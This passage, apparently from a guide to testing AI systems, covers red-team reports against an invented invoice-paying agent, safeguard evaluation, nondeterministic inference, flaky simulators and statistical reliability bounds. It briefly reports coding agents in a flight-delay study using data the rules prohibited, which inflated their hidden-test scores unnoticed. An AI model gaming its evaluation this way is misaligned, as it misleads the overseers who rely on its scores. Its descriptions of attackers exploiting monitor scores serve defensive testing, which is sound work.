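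The result of such a test depends on who did the testing, for how long and with what access. The statement "Our testers found no successful attack" could be true after one beginner has tested for an afternoon. The next table shows an invented report on the invoice agent, in which testers had up to 40 hours and stopped at their first successful attack.

| Tester | Experience | Access | Hours | Unauthorized payment |
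|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Specialist in attacks on language models | Email and the monitor's scores | 6 | Yes |
| B | Specialist in attacks on language models | Email and the monitor's scores | 11 | Yes |
| C | Specialist in attacks on language models | Email only | 30 | Yes |
| D | General software tester | Email only | 40 | No |
| E | General software tester | Email only | 40 | No |

The agent fails because tester C, who had only the access in the threat model, succeeded well within the budget of 160 hours. The testers needed 127 hours for three successes, an average of about 42 hours per success. But testers who could see the monitor's scores needed only 8.5 hours per success, while the others worked 110 hours for one.

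If tester C had also failed after 40 hours, the three testers with email access would have spent 120 hours in total. That is less than the budget, so the company could not have claimed that the agent withstands the attacker it described. The report should also record the number of attempts, the tools and computing power the testers used, the version they tested, and whether each successful attack works when repeated.

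Companies can make up for limited testing time by giving testers more access than a real attacker would have. Kaufmann and colleagues gave their attacks full access partly to avoid slow searches that use only inputs and outputs. If testers with extra access find nothing, that is stronger evidence that the system resists attack than if they had worked from outside. If they find an attack, someone still has to check whether an attacker without that access could find it too.

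The UK AI Security Institute describes how a developer could use red teaming to estimate the effort attackers need to get past its safeguards. Testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the institute suggests testing them separately and combining the results. The developer then enters the combined results into a model of how much the safeguards would reduce misuse in practice. But if one safeguard takes 10 hours to defeat and another takes 20, defeating both takes 30 hours only if no single attack works on both. At least some tests should therefore use the complete product.

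### Five steps and a schedule

In February 2025 the institute set out a procedure for testing safeguards against misuse, meaning measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

1. *State the requirements.* The developer turns a rule for users, such as a ban on using the model for cyber attacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The developer also names the attackers it has considered and the assumptions it has made.
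2. *List the safeguards.* Some stop people who have access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it, some keep attackers from getting access at all, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. *Collect evidence.* This can include red teaming of single safeguards or the whole set, tests on existing data sets, and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
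4. *Plan regular reassessment.* The developer decides how it will keep checking that the safeguards meet the requirements.
5. *Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.* The developer writes a justification covering both the present and the future, and ideally lets outsiders criticize it and publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

The last step of the procedure depends on the plan for reassessment as well as on good test results. The institute says reassessment is needed because people keep developing new jailbreaks, so safeguards that were strong enough at release may not stay that way. Rerunning last year's attacks on an unchanged chatbot would probably give similar results, but would not show whether it can resist this year's attacks. Reassessment therefore has to include new attacks and new work by adaptive testers.

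The institute's summary does not specify how often to reassess. A company could retest at a fixed interval, such as every three months, and also whenever someone publishes a new kind of attack, the supplier updates the model or the product gains a new ability, such as making payments. It should review the threat model at the same time, since €5,000 may pay for a much more capable attack next year than it does now.

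## What makes a test of a learned component reproducible?

An attack that succeeds against the invoice agent may fail when the tester repeats it, even though nobody has changed the product. Whether the test is still reproducible depends on what has to stay the same. The table shows three possible aims for the clinical trial assistant, which has to refuse requests for a diagnosis.

| Aim | What has to match | Example |
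|---|---|---|
| Same output | Every bit of the output | The assistant refuses again in exactly the same words |
| Same verdict | Pass or fail on the same test case | It refuses again in different words |
| Same conclusion | The finding of another team with its own test cases | The team writes 200 new requests and also finds that the assistant answers about 3% of them |

Developers looking for a fault want the same output when a test is repeated, so they can replay the failure. A release check needs the same verdict, or a harmless update may appear to have broken something. Customers mostly depend on the conclusion staying the same.

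A test's overall result can be reproducible even when its individual verdicts are not. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the same agent five times. The agent's quality score averaged 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.9, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. Of the rest, 15 passed every time and one failed every time.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical text

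A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. A tester can fix the *seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator, or set the *temperature* to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. In theory, the same prompt then produces the same text.

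*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which an open Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

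The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server processes requests from many users together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The same batch gives the same result every time, but the user can't control which other requests are in it. Thinking Machines Lab found that the variation doesn't come from processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation.

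Rounding changes the text only when two tokens have almost the same probability. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run. On another run it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

One study ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the usual 16-bit arithmetic, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero on the competition and below 0.4 points on two other test sets.

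The other remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 texts were identical, but in a separate speed test, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. The widely used server programs vLLM and SGLang now have modes of this kind. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that these modes take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, and developed a method that takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Under SGLang's standard settings, a change in server load alone changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems.

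Testers should check that such a mode works for their own model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens when the server splits, groups or reuses its work differently. They tested four setups of the two programs' deterministic modes. With a Llama model, three of the four matched bit for bit in all 784 comparisons. With a small Gemma model, none matched in every comparison, and one vLLM setup matched in only 193 of the 296 comparisons that varied the batch. Different scores often lead to the same text, but testers can't rely on that.

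When a supplier runs the server, the tester usually can't choose the mode or the arithmetic, and sometimes can't control the temperature either. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting.

### Simulators that vary between runs

Driving simulators are supposed to repeat a scene exactly when given the same seed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists reasons they may not, including physics calculations, image rendering and parts of the program that run at the same time. Testers call a test *flaky* if it passes on some runs and fails on others with the same product.

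Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common simulator flakiness is. They generated random scenarios for five combinations of simulator and driving system and ran each scenario ten times. In four of the combinations, the car had to stay in its lane, keep its distance from vehicles and fixed objects, and reach its destination. The fifth tested only lane keeping.

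| Simulator and driving system | Scenarios | Flaky tests, depending on the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several neural networks) | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 100 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty single-lane road | 1,000 | 1% |

Some testers discard flaky tests. To see what this loses, two of the researchers watched the reruns of 40 flaky tests in CARLA. Something physically impossible happened in only one, when the streets disappeared from under the car. In the others, the car's behavior varied between runs in ways that may point to real faults, such as hitting another vehicle in some runs but not others.

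Running each scenario only once also misses failures. With Pylot, running 1,000 scenarios once each found 19 in which the car got too close to another vehicle, and running each ten times found 66. The difference is consistent with the 6% of tests that were flaky. The corresponding counts for lane keeping with CARLA's built-in controller, 203 and 611, are hard to accept because only about 60 in 1,000 of those tests were flaky, so repeating them should have added at most about 60 failures.

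Developers can replay a failure exactly if they record the messages inside the car's software. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, fed recorded inputs to the module that plans the car's path and reproduced the same 658 collision failures every time. A black-box tester, who can't access these internals, can run the scene in a second simulator instead. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats results as more reliable when two simulators agree. A crash in only one simulator is still worth investigating, since either could be the more realistic one.

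### Agents, websites and judges

Small differences between runs of an agent grow, because each action determines what the agent sees next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents attempt 500 real software problems ten times in each of 12 setups, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each setup, the share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove this gap, and one agent at that setting solved 19.8% of the problems in its worst run and 25.2% in its best.

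In one pair of runs, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting two figures besides the average. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *m* runs of a task, the chance that *k* runs picked from these all succeed is

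C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *m*. The average over all tasks is called *pass^k*. The companion figure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of the *k* runs succeeds. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

For a risk control, the most important figure is usually the probability that it works on every attempt, because people can try again. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting an answer at least once.

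The models in that study were modest even in early 2026, but newer ones also vary from run to run. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each and scored the improved programs by AUROC. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparisons using three runs per pairing put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

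Test results can also vary because websites and tools change. Suppose an agent has to book the cheapest flight, and the tester wrote down the right answer on Monday. If a different flight becomes the cheapest on Tuesday, a correct booking fails the test. The tester can avoid this by using a saved copy of the site, but the copy may not respond to unexpected clicks as the real site would.

Apart from making errors, a model judge can give the same output different scores on different days. The tester can measure this by having the judge rescore saved outputs, since any change must then come from the judge. In *AgentLens*, whether the agent finished the task accounted for 60% of the variance, more than changes in the judge's scores did. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of the opposite problem, a scorer so coarse that it gives very different runs the same score and makes an inconsistent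 agent look stable.

### A procedure for repeatable tests

The steps below use the invoice agent as an example.

1. *Pin the versions.* Record the exact versions of the model, the agent software and every tool. Use a dated model name if there is one, because a provider can point a name like "latest" to a different model. For a model on your own machines, keep a checksum of its files, a short code that changes if the files do.
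2. *Record the settings.* These include the seed, temperature, length limits, full prompts, tool descriptions, chip type and batch settings. Write down the defaults as well. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka set no reasoning level, so their models used the default, and a provider could change that default later.
3. *Save the outside world.* Before each run, restore the same mailbox, supplier list and bank balance. Set the clock to a fixed date too, since an invoice that was due next week in March is overdue in May.
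4. *Fix the pass rule.* Besides the pass mark, write down before the first run how many runs there will be and what to do with runs that crash, so that nobody can dismiss an awkward failure as a technical problem.
5. *Repeat each case from a fresh start.* Clear the agent's memory between runs, or the second run may benefit from the first.
6. *Keep the complete record.* Save every output, action and judge's score, including those from failed runs. Another team can then apply a different judge without running the agent again.
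7. *Report a rate.* "Three unauthorized payments in 200 runs" tells the reader far more than "fail", and another team can compare its own count with it.

These steps make the same verdict more likely but don't guarantee it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the data, prompt, computing budget, machine type and agent versions, and the results still varied.

### How many times to run one case

Suppose the invoice agent pays a particular forged invoice in 5% of runs. A single run misses this fault 95% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing the fault at least once in *n* runs is

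1 − 0.95ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the tester needs 59 runs.

| Runs of the case | Chance of seeing a 5% fault | Chance of seeing a 1% fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% |
| 299 | more than 99.9% | 95% |

The same arithmetic applies after a repair. If a developer changes the prompt, reruns the forged invoice once and sees no payment, the result is very weak evidence that the change worked, because the old version would also have passed 95% of the time.

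With a deterministic server, a fixed seed and a restored mailbox, all 59 runs give the same result, so the tester has made only one observation. If customers will use the agent with random sampling, the tester should vary the seed and record each one so that they can replay any failure. Runs can also be less independent than they look, for example if the tester makes all 59 within a minute on a quiet server.

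Comparing two versions takes a different calculation. If the overall score of a test set has a standard deviation *s* between runs, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

runs of the whole set. With the median standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues found, 1.5 percentage points, this gives 9 runs for a difference of 2 points and 36 for a difference of 1 point. For the differences between agents on the flight-delay task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that it would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

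All these figures concern repeats of the same cases. How many different cases a tester needs is a separate calculation.

### When to stop

Rerunning a failed test until it passes makes it more likely that an agent passes by luck. Suppose the agent fails a case in 10% of runs, and the rule allows at most one failure in a batch of 20 runs. The agent has a 39% chance of passing one batch. If the tester dismisses a failed batch as a fluke and tries again, up to three batches in all, the chance of a pass rises to 77%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly warns against picking the best run after seeing the results.

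The simplest safe rule is to fix the number of runs and report all of them. This can waste runs, because some rates take far fewer to estimate than others. Estimating a rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 385 runs if the true rate is 50%, but only about 73 if it is 95%. A tester who doesn't know the rate in advance has to plan for the larger number.

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, an open-source tool that determines during a test when to stop. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool tracks the *credible interval*, the range that probably contains the true rate given the results so far. It stops testing a task, or a whole group of tasks, when this interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned end. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* sets out the statistical model behind the tool.

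In AISI's trials on public benchmarks, optstop cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. AISI says the saving would be smaller if fewer runs had been planned. The tool logs each decision to stop and the reason for it. The tasks have to come in random order, because a test that began with the easy ones might stop too soon.

Early stopping is riskiest with rare events. If an attack works once in 300 attempts, the first 50 will probably all fail, and the success rate will seem to have settled at zero. optstop therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. AISI describes this safeguard for rare successes, so a tester looking for rare failures should probably count the harmful event as the "success". For a serious hazard, it is safer to also set a minimum number of runs, such as the 299 needed for a 1% fault. Testers can first try the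 tool on finished results, or have it report when it would have stopped while the full test continues.

### Published and secret test sets

If testers publish their cases, anyone can rerun them, find wrong labels and dispute the verdicts. Readers could find the gaps in SMIRK's 25 scenarios only because its makers published them. But developers can also tune a product to published cases, and the answers may be in a model's training data. Keeping the test set secret prevents most of this, but outsiders then have to trust the tester. The set also doesn't stay entirely secret if the model is hosted, because the provider receives the questions during testing.

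The flight-delay study shows a limit of keeping test data hidden. The agents could check their work against one labelled file, and the researchers scored the finished programs on a million hidden flights from the same year. In ten of 312 runs, the program used data in ways the rules prohibited, for instance by training on the labelled file. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores on the hidden flights. The scores did not reveal the violations because the extra data from the same year improved the predictions. The researchers found the violations by examining the code.

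They then tried the programs on flights from the following year, and only a third of the improvement remained. The hidden flights were too similar to the data the agents had worked with, although nobody had leaked them. As with held-out attacks, a secret test set gives better evidence if it also comes from a different period or source.

Testers can combine the two approaches by dividing their cases at random, publishing one half and keeping the other secret. If a product passes 96% of the published cases and 81% of the secret ones, and both halves are large, its developers have probably tuned it to the published half. Testers can publish a checksum of the secret half at the start and the cases when they retire the set. Anyone can then confirm that the testers didn't alter the cases after seeing the results.

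### When the provider offers no fixed version

A company that tests a hosted model in March may be using a different one in April. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 models. All but three of the changes involved open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two said they could not share details, and one of these added that it makes changes regularly.

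The method in that study needs the probabilities of the tokens, which many providers withhold. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the text. Its method looks for *border inputs*, prompts on which a tiny change to the model has a large effect on the output. A good candidate is a prompt that the model answers with either of two words about equally often. A small change to the model might move the share of "yes" answers from 50% to 70%, and running the prompt 100 times before and after the change would normally reveal this. The same shift in the model's scores would move a share of 99% only to 99.6%, which is too little to notice. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best one that relies on text alone.

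An outside tester can build such a check into the test:

- Choose about 20 control prompts, including some border inputs, and run each many times at the start, in the middle and at the end.
- Finish the main test within a few days, and record the time of every request and any version name that the provider returns.
- When comparing two products, alternate between them, so that a busy server or a passing fault is less likely to affect only one.
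- If the control answers shift, report the results before and after the shift separately.

The control prompts can miss a change that affects only topics they don't cover, and they can't show whether a change made the product safer or less safe. The tester should therefore date the result, for example "4 failures in 300 runs between 3 and 5 March", and run the main test again when the answers to the control prompts change. A company that needs a fixed version for longer can ask the provider to guarantee one in the contract, or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

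## How much does a clean test record prove?

A product that passes every test may still fail in use, but the more tests it passes, the stronger the evidence that it rarely fails. Suppose the invoice agent mishandles a share *p* of its tasks. If the tester picks tasks at random from real use and the results are independent, the agent passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, just as for repeated runs of one case. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests, so 100 passes are weak evidence against a 1% failure rate.

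Testers usually reject a failure rate if a product with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the *zero-failure bound* at 95% confidence:

upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column of the table applies if the tester decided before the test to allow one failure.

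| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, no failures | Tests needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

The 95% means that of all products that fail more than 1% of the time, at most one in 20 would pass 299 tests. It is not the probability that a particular product is good, which also depends on what the tester knew about the product beforehand.

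SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, passed all 25 of its original pedestrian scenarios and all 13 object scenarios. The formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 11.3% for the pedestrian scenarios and 20.6% for the object scenarios. If the requirement had been to avoid a collision instead of just to brake, SMIRK would have failed two of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, and their bound would be 23.1%.

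### Sampling from the operational profile

Even these modest bounds do not strictly hold for SMIRK, because a program chose the scenarios to cover combinations of values. The formula requires a random sample from the *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. An invented example shows why the frequencies matter. Two companies use the same invoice agent:

| Kind of invoice | Agent's failure rate | Share at company A | Share at company B |
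|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 0.1% | 98% | 60% |
| Foreign currency | 5% | 2% | 40% |
| All invoices | | 0.2% failures | 2.1% failures |

A failure rate measured on company A's invoices would be ten times too low for company B. Zhao (2026) therefore argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a reliability claim about a language model has to name the users and the conditions of use. A benchmark of difficult questions shows where a model is weak, but its score is not the failure rate any particular user will see.

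SMIRK has no operational profile because it runs only in a simulator. If the program had picked the 25 scenarios at random from the 2,430 combinations, the 11.3% bound would hold for a world where all combinations are equally common. On a real country road, some combinations would be far more common than others, so the bound could be higher or lower.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes an operational design domain as an operational profile without the frequencies. A tester can cover every part of the domain and still not know how often a car will crash. Testing by distance driven comes closer to random sampling, because scenarios occur about as often as they do in use.

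Chosen tests may also find more faults without making the product much more reliable. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

Testers can estimate a failure rate from deliberately difficult tests if they weight the results by how often each condition occurs in real use. Suppose a tester runs a self-driving car through 500 random day scenes and 500 random night scenes, and it fails one day scene and ten night scenes. The raw failure rate is 1.1%. If only 10% of driving happens at night, the estimate for real use is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.38%. The scenes in each group still have to be a random sample of that kind of driving.

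The bound also depends on the test oracle catching every failure. If a model judge flags only 60% of bad outputs, 299 unflagged outputs rule out a failure rate above about 1.7%, not 1%.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Some products need failure rates too low to verify with a practical number of tests. For civil aircraft, the usual requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

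Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated what a period without failures says about the future. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge, for whom every rate is equally plausible. If the software has run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without one is

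t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer can give even odds of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only about a one in a thousand chance of surviving another million. Even odds for a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli asked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long a test would take to produce a single failure. If the probability of failure is one in a billion for a 10-hour flight, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. One system would take 1,141,550 years on average to fail, and 10,000 copies tested together would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure. A single failure gives a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate, so a useful test would take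 even longer.

They also examined the common workaround of having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. Learned components are no safer from joint failures, since language models from different companies often give the same wrong answers.

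For road vehicles, the best-known calculation is by Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's rate is no higher, it would have to drive

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, and at the human rate those would occur over about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

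A larger fleet would still have to drive 275 million miles, but it would finish sooner. Under the same assumptions, 3,000 cars would take about five months, but a company can hardly run such a fleet before it has decided that the cars are safe enough for public roads. Less severe events are much easier to measure. Police reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would rule out a higher rate.

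### Counting what the maker knew beforehand

These calculations use only the test results, although makers usually have other reasons to expect a product to work. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor states a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when the test finds no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's details.

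*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial statement of prior belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.01%". The method uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the product. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to self-driving cars.

Suppose the makers of an emergency brake for warehouse vehicles have that 90% confidence and want to show that the brake fails in at most 0.1% of emergencies. The worst prior puts all its weight on two failure rates. It gives 90% to a rate of exactly 0.01%, the worst that the makers' statement allows for a good brake. The other 10% goes to a rate just above 0.1%, since a bad brake with that rate is the hardest to expose. After *n* passes, the confidence that the brake meets the 0.1% limit is

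0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

With 830 passes, this is 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.044) = 95%. The next table repeats the calculation for other priors.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 0.01% | Passes needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The zero-failure bound needs 2,995 passes for the same limit. The two kinds of confidence have different meanings, but the comparison shows how much the prior contributes. With a 90% prior, the makers need almost three quarters fewer tests. With a 95% prior, they need none, because they already believed something stronger than what they set out to show. The method never supports a limit below 0.01%, however many tests the brake passes, because the makers stated no belief about lower rates.

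Zhao, Salako and colleagues assumed some prior confidence that a self-driving car is 100 times as safe as human drivers. If that confidence is 90%, the car would need to drive 69 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 476 million miles if the confidence is 10%.

The prior therefore needs good evidence of its own, which might come from a record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees *m* successes in *m* projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (m + 1) / (m + 2). Eight successes give the 90% needed for the warehouse brake. But without evidence from years of use, showing that one earlier brake had a failure rate of at most 0.01% takes about 30,000 passed tests, so showing it for all eight takes about 240,000. The new brake also has to be similar to the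 old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. Similarity is even harder to judge when the software is a newly trained network.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and has no learned components, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The argument is more convincing for a subsystem that reacts to a radar distance than for one that has to recognize a pedestrian.

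For extreme reliability requirements, an assessor's conclusion depends almost entirely on their prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who, after 1,000 hours without a failure, concludes that a system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In their two worked cases, the assessor must have put that chance at 46% or more before the test.

### After the first failure

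A failure is strong evidence against an optimistic prior. If one death occurs during testing, Zhao, Salako and colleagues' method with a 90% prior requires 3.88 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles. A Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely before testing requires 1.15 billion miles.

The type of failure matters too. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a runtime monitor that either allows or overrides a car's planned movement. The monitor can fail through a false alarm or a miss. If the log records one failure but not its type, more failure-free decisions can restore the assessor's confidence.

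If the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, confidence may fall permanently to zero. A sceptic could have believed beforehand that a good monitor fails only by missing dangers, and would then take a false alarm as proof that this monitor is not good. The assessor can exclude this belief only with evidence that even good monitors sometimes raise false alarms. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor with such evidence still needed about 1,000 times as many further decisions as one who did not know the failure's type. A less detailed log can therefore make the product look better than the evidence justifies, even under a method designed to be cautious.

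### What voids the bound

The bound applies to one version of a product under one operational profile, and only if the tests are independent. If any of these conditions fails, the calculated bound may be far too low.

Testers can easily overlook that their tests depend on each other, and dependent tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. A monitor that decides ten times a second makes three million decisions in 83 hours of driving. Three million independent decisions without a failure would be enough to show a failure rate below one in a million, but decisions a tenth of a second apart concern almost the same scene. If 3,000 pictures come from 30 drives, and the detector either handles a whole drive or fails throughout it, the tester has only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Similarly, repeating SMIRK's 25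 scenarios with changes of up to 10% produced another 25 passes, but far less new evidence than 25 independent tests would have.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. In Salako and Muhammad's example, if the assessor has any doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence first rises with the number of failure-free decisions and then falls towards zero. A very long run without failures can mean that the monitor is good or that the car has stayed in easy conditions.

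Language models raise the same problem when one task affects the next. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without failure. Its method weights each kind of task by its share of real use and accepts a range of priors. The method also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so it does not suit an agent that remembers earlier tasks.

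Retuning after a failure also invalidates the bound. If the invoice agent fails its 250th test and the developers change its prompt, the 249 earlier passes came from a different version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can show that it did not. Trying new versions until one passes also raises the chance of a lucky pass, as rerunning a failed batch does. With ten versions that each fail 1% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes its own 299 fresh tests.

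Repairs also bring diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find.

Old test results still count after the profile changes, but they count for less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticizes the common practice of either reusing all the old evidence or discarding it. In the paper's example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the paper's method guarantees 84% confidence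 that the car fails in at most 0.1% of scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to only 90%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have raised it as much, and each additional winter scenario helps less than the one before.

The same kind of calculation applies to a new version of the product. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the 69 million miles in Zhao, Salako and colleagues' example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. Such confidence is hard to justify for a retrained network, which may do better on average but worse around construction workers. A company that uses a hosted model may not know that the version has changed.

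### Conditions with no known frequency

A failure rate measured in known conditions leaves out everything else the product will meet. If *u* is the share of use that falls outside the tested conditions, *r* the failure rate inside them and *q* the failure rate outside, then

overall failure rate = (1 − u) × r + u × q

Suppose 2,995 passes have shown that the failure rate in known conditions (*r*) is at most 0.1%. If 1% of real use involves untested conditions (*u*) and the product fails in half of those cases (*q*), the overall failure rate can reach 0.6%. If *u* is 10%, it can reach 5.1%. More tests in known conditions reduce uncertainty about *r* but provide no information about *u* or *q*.

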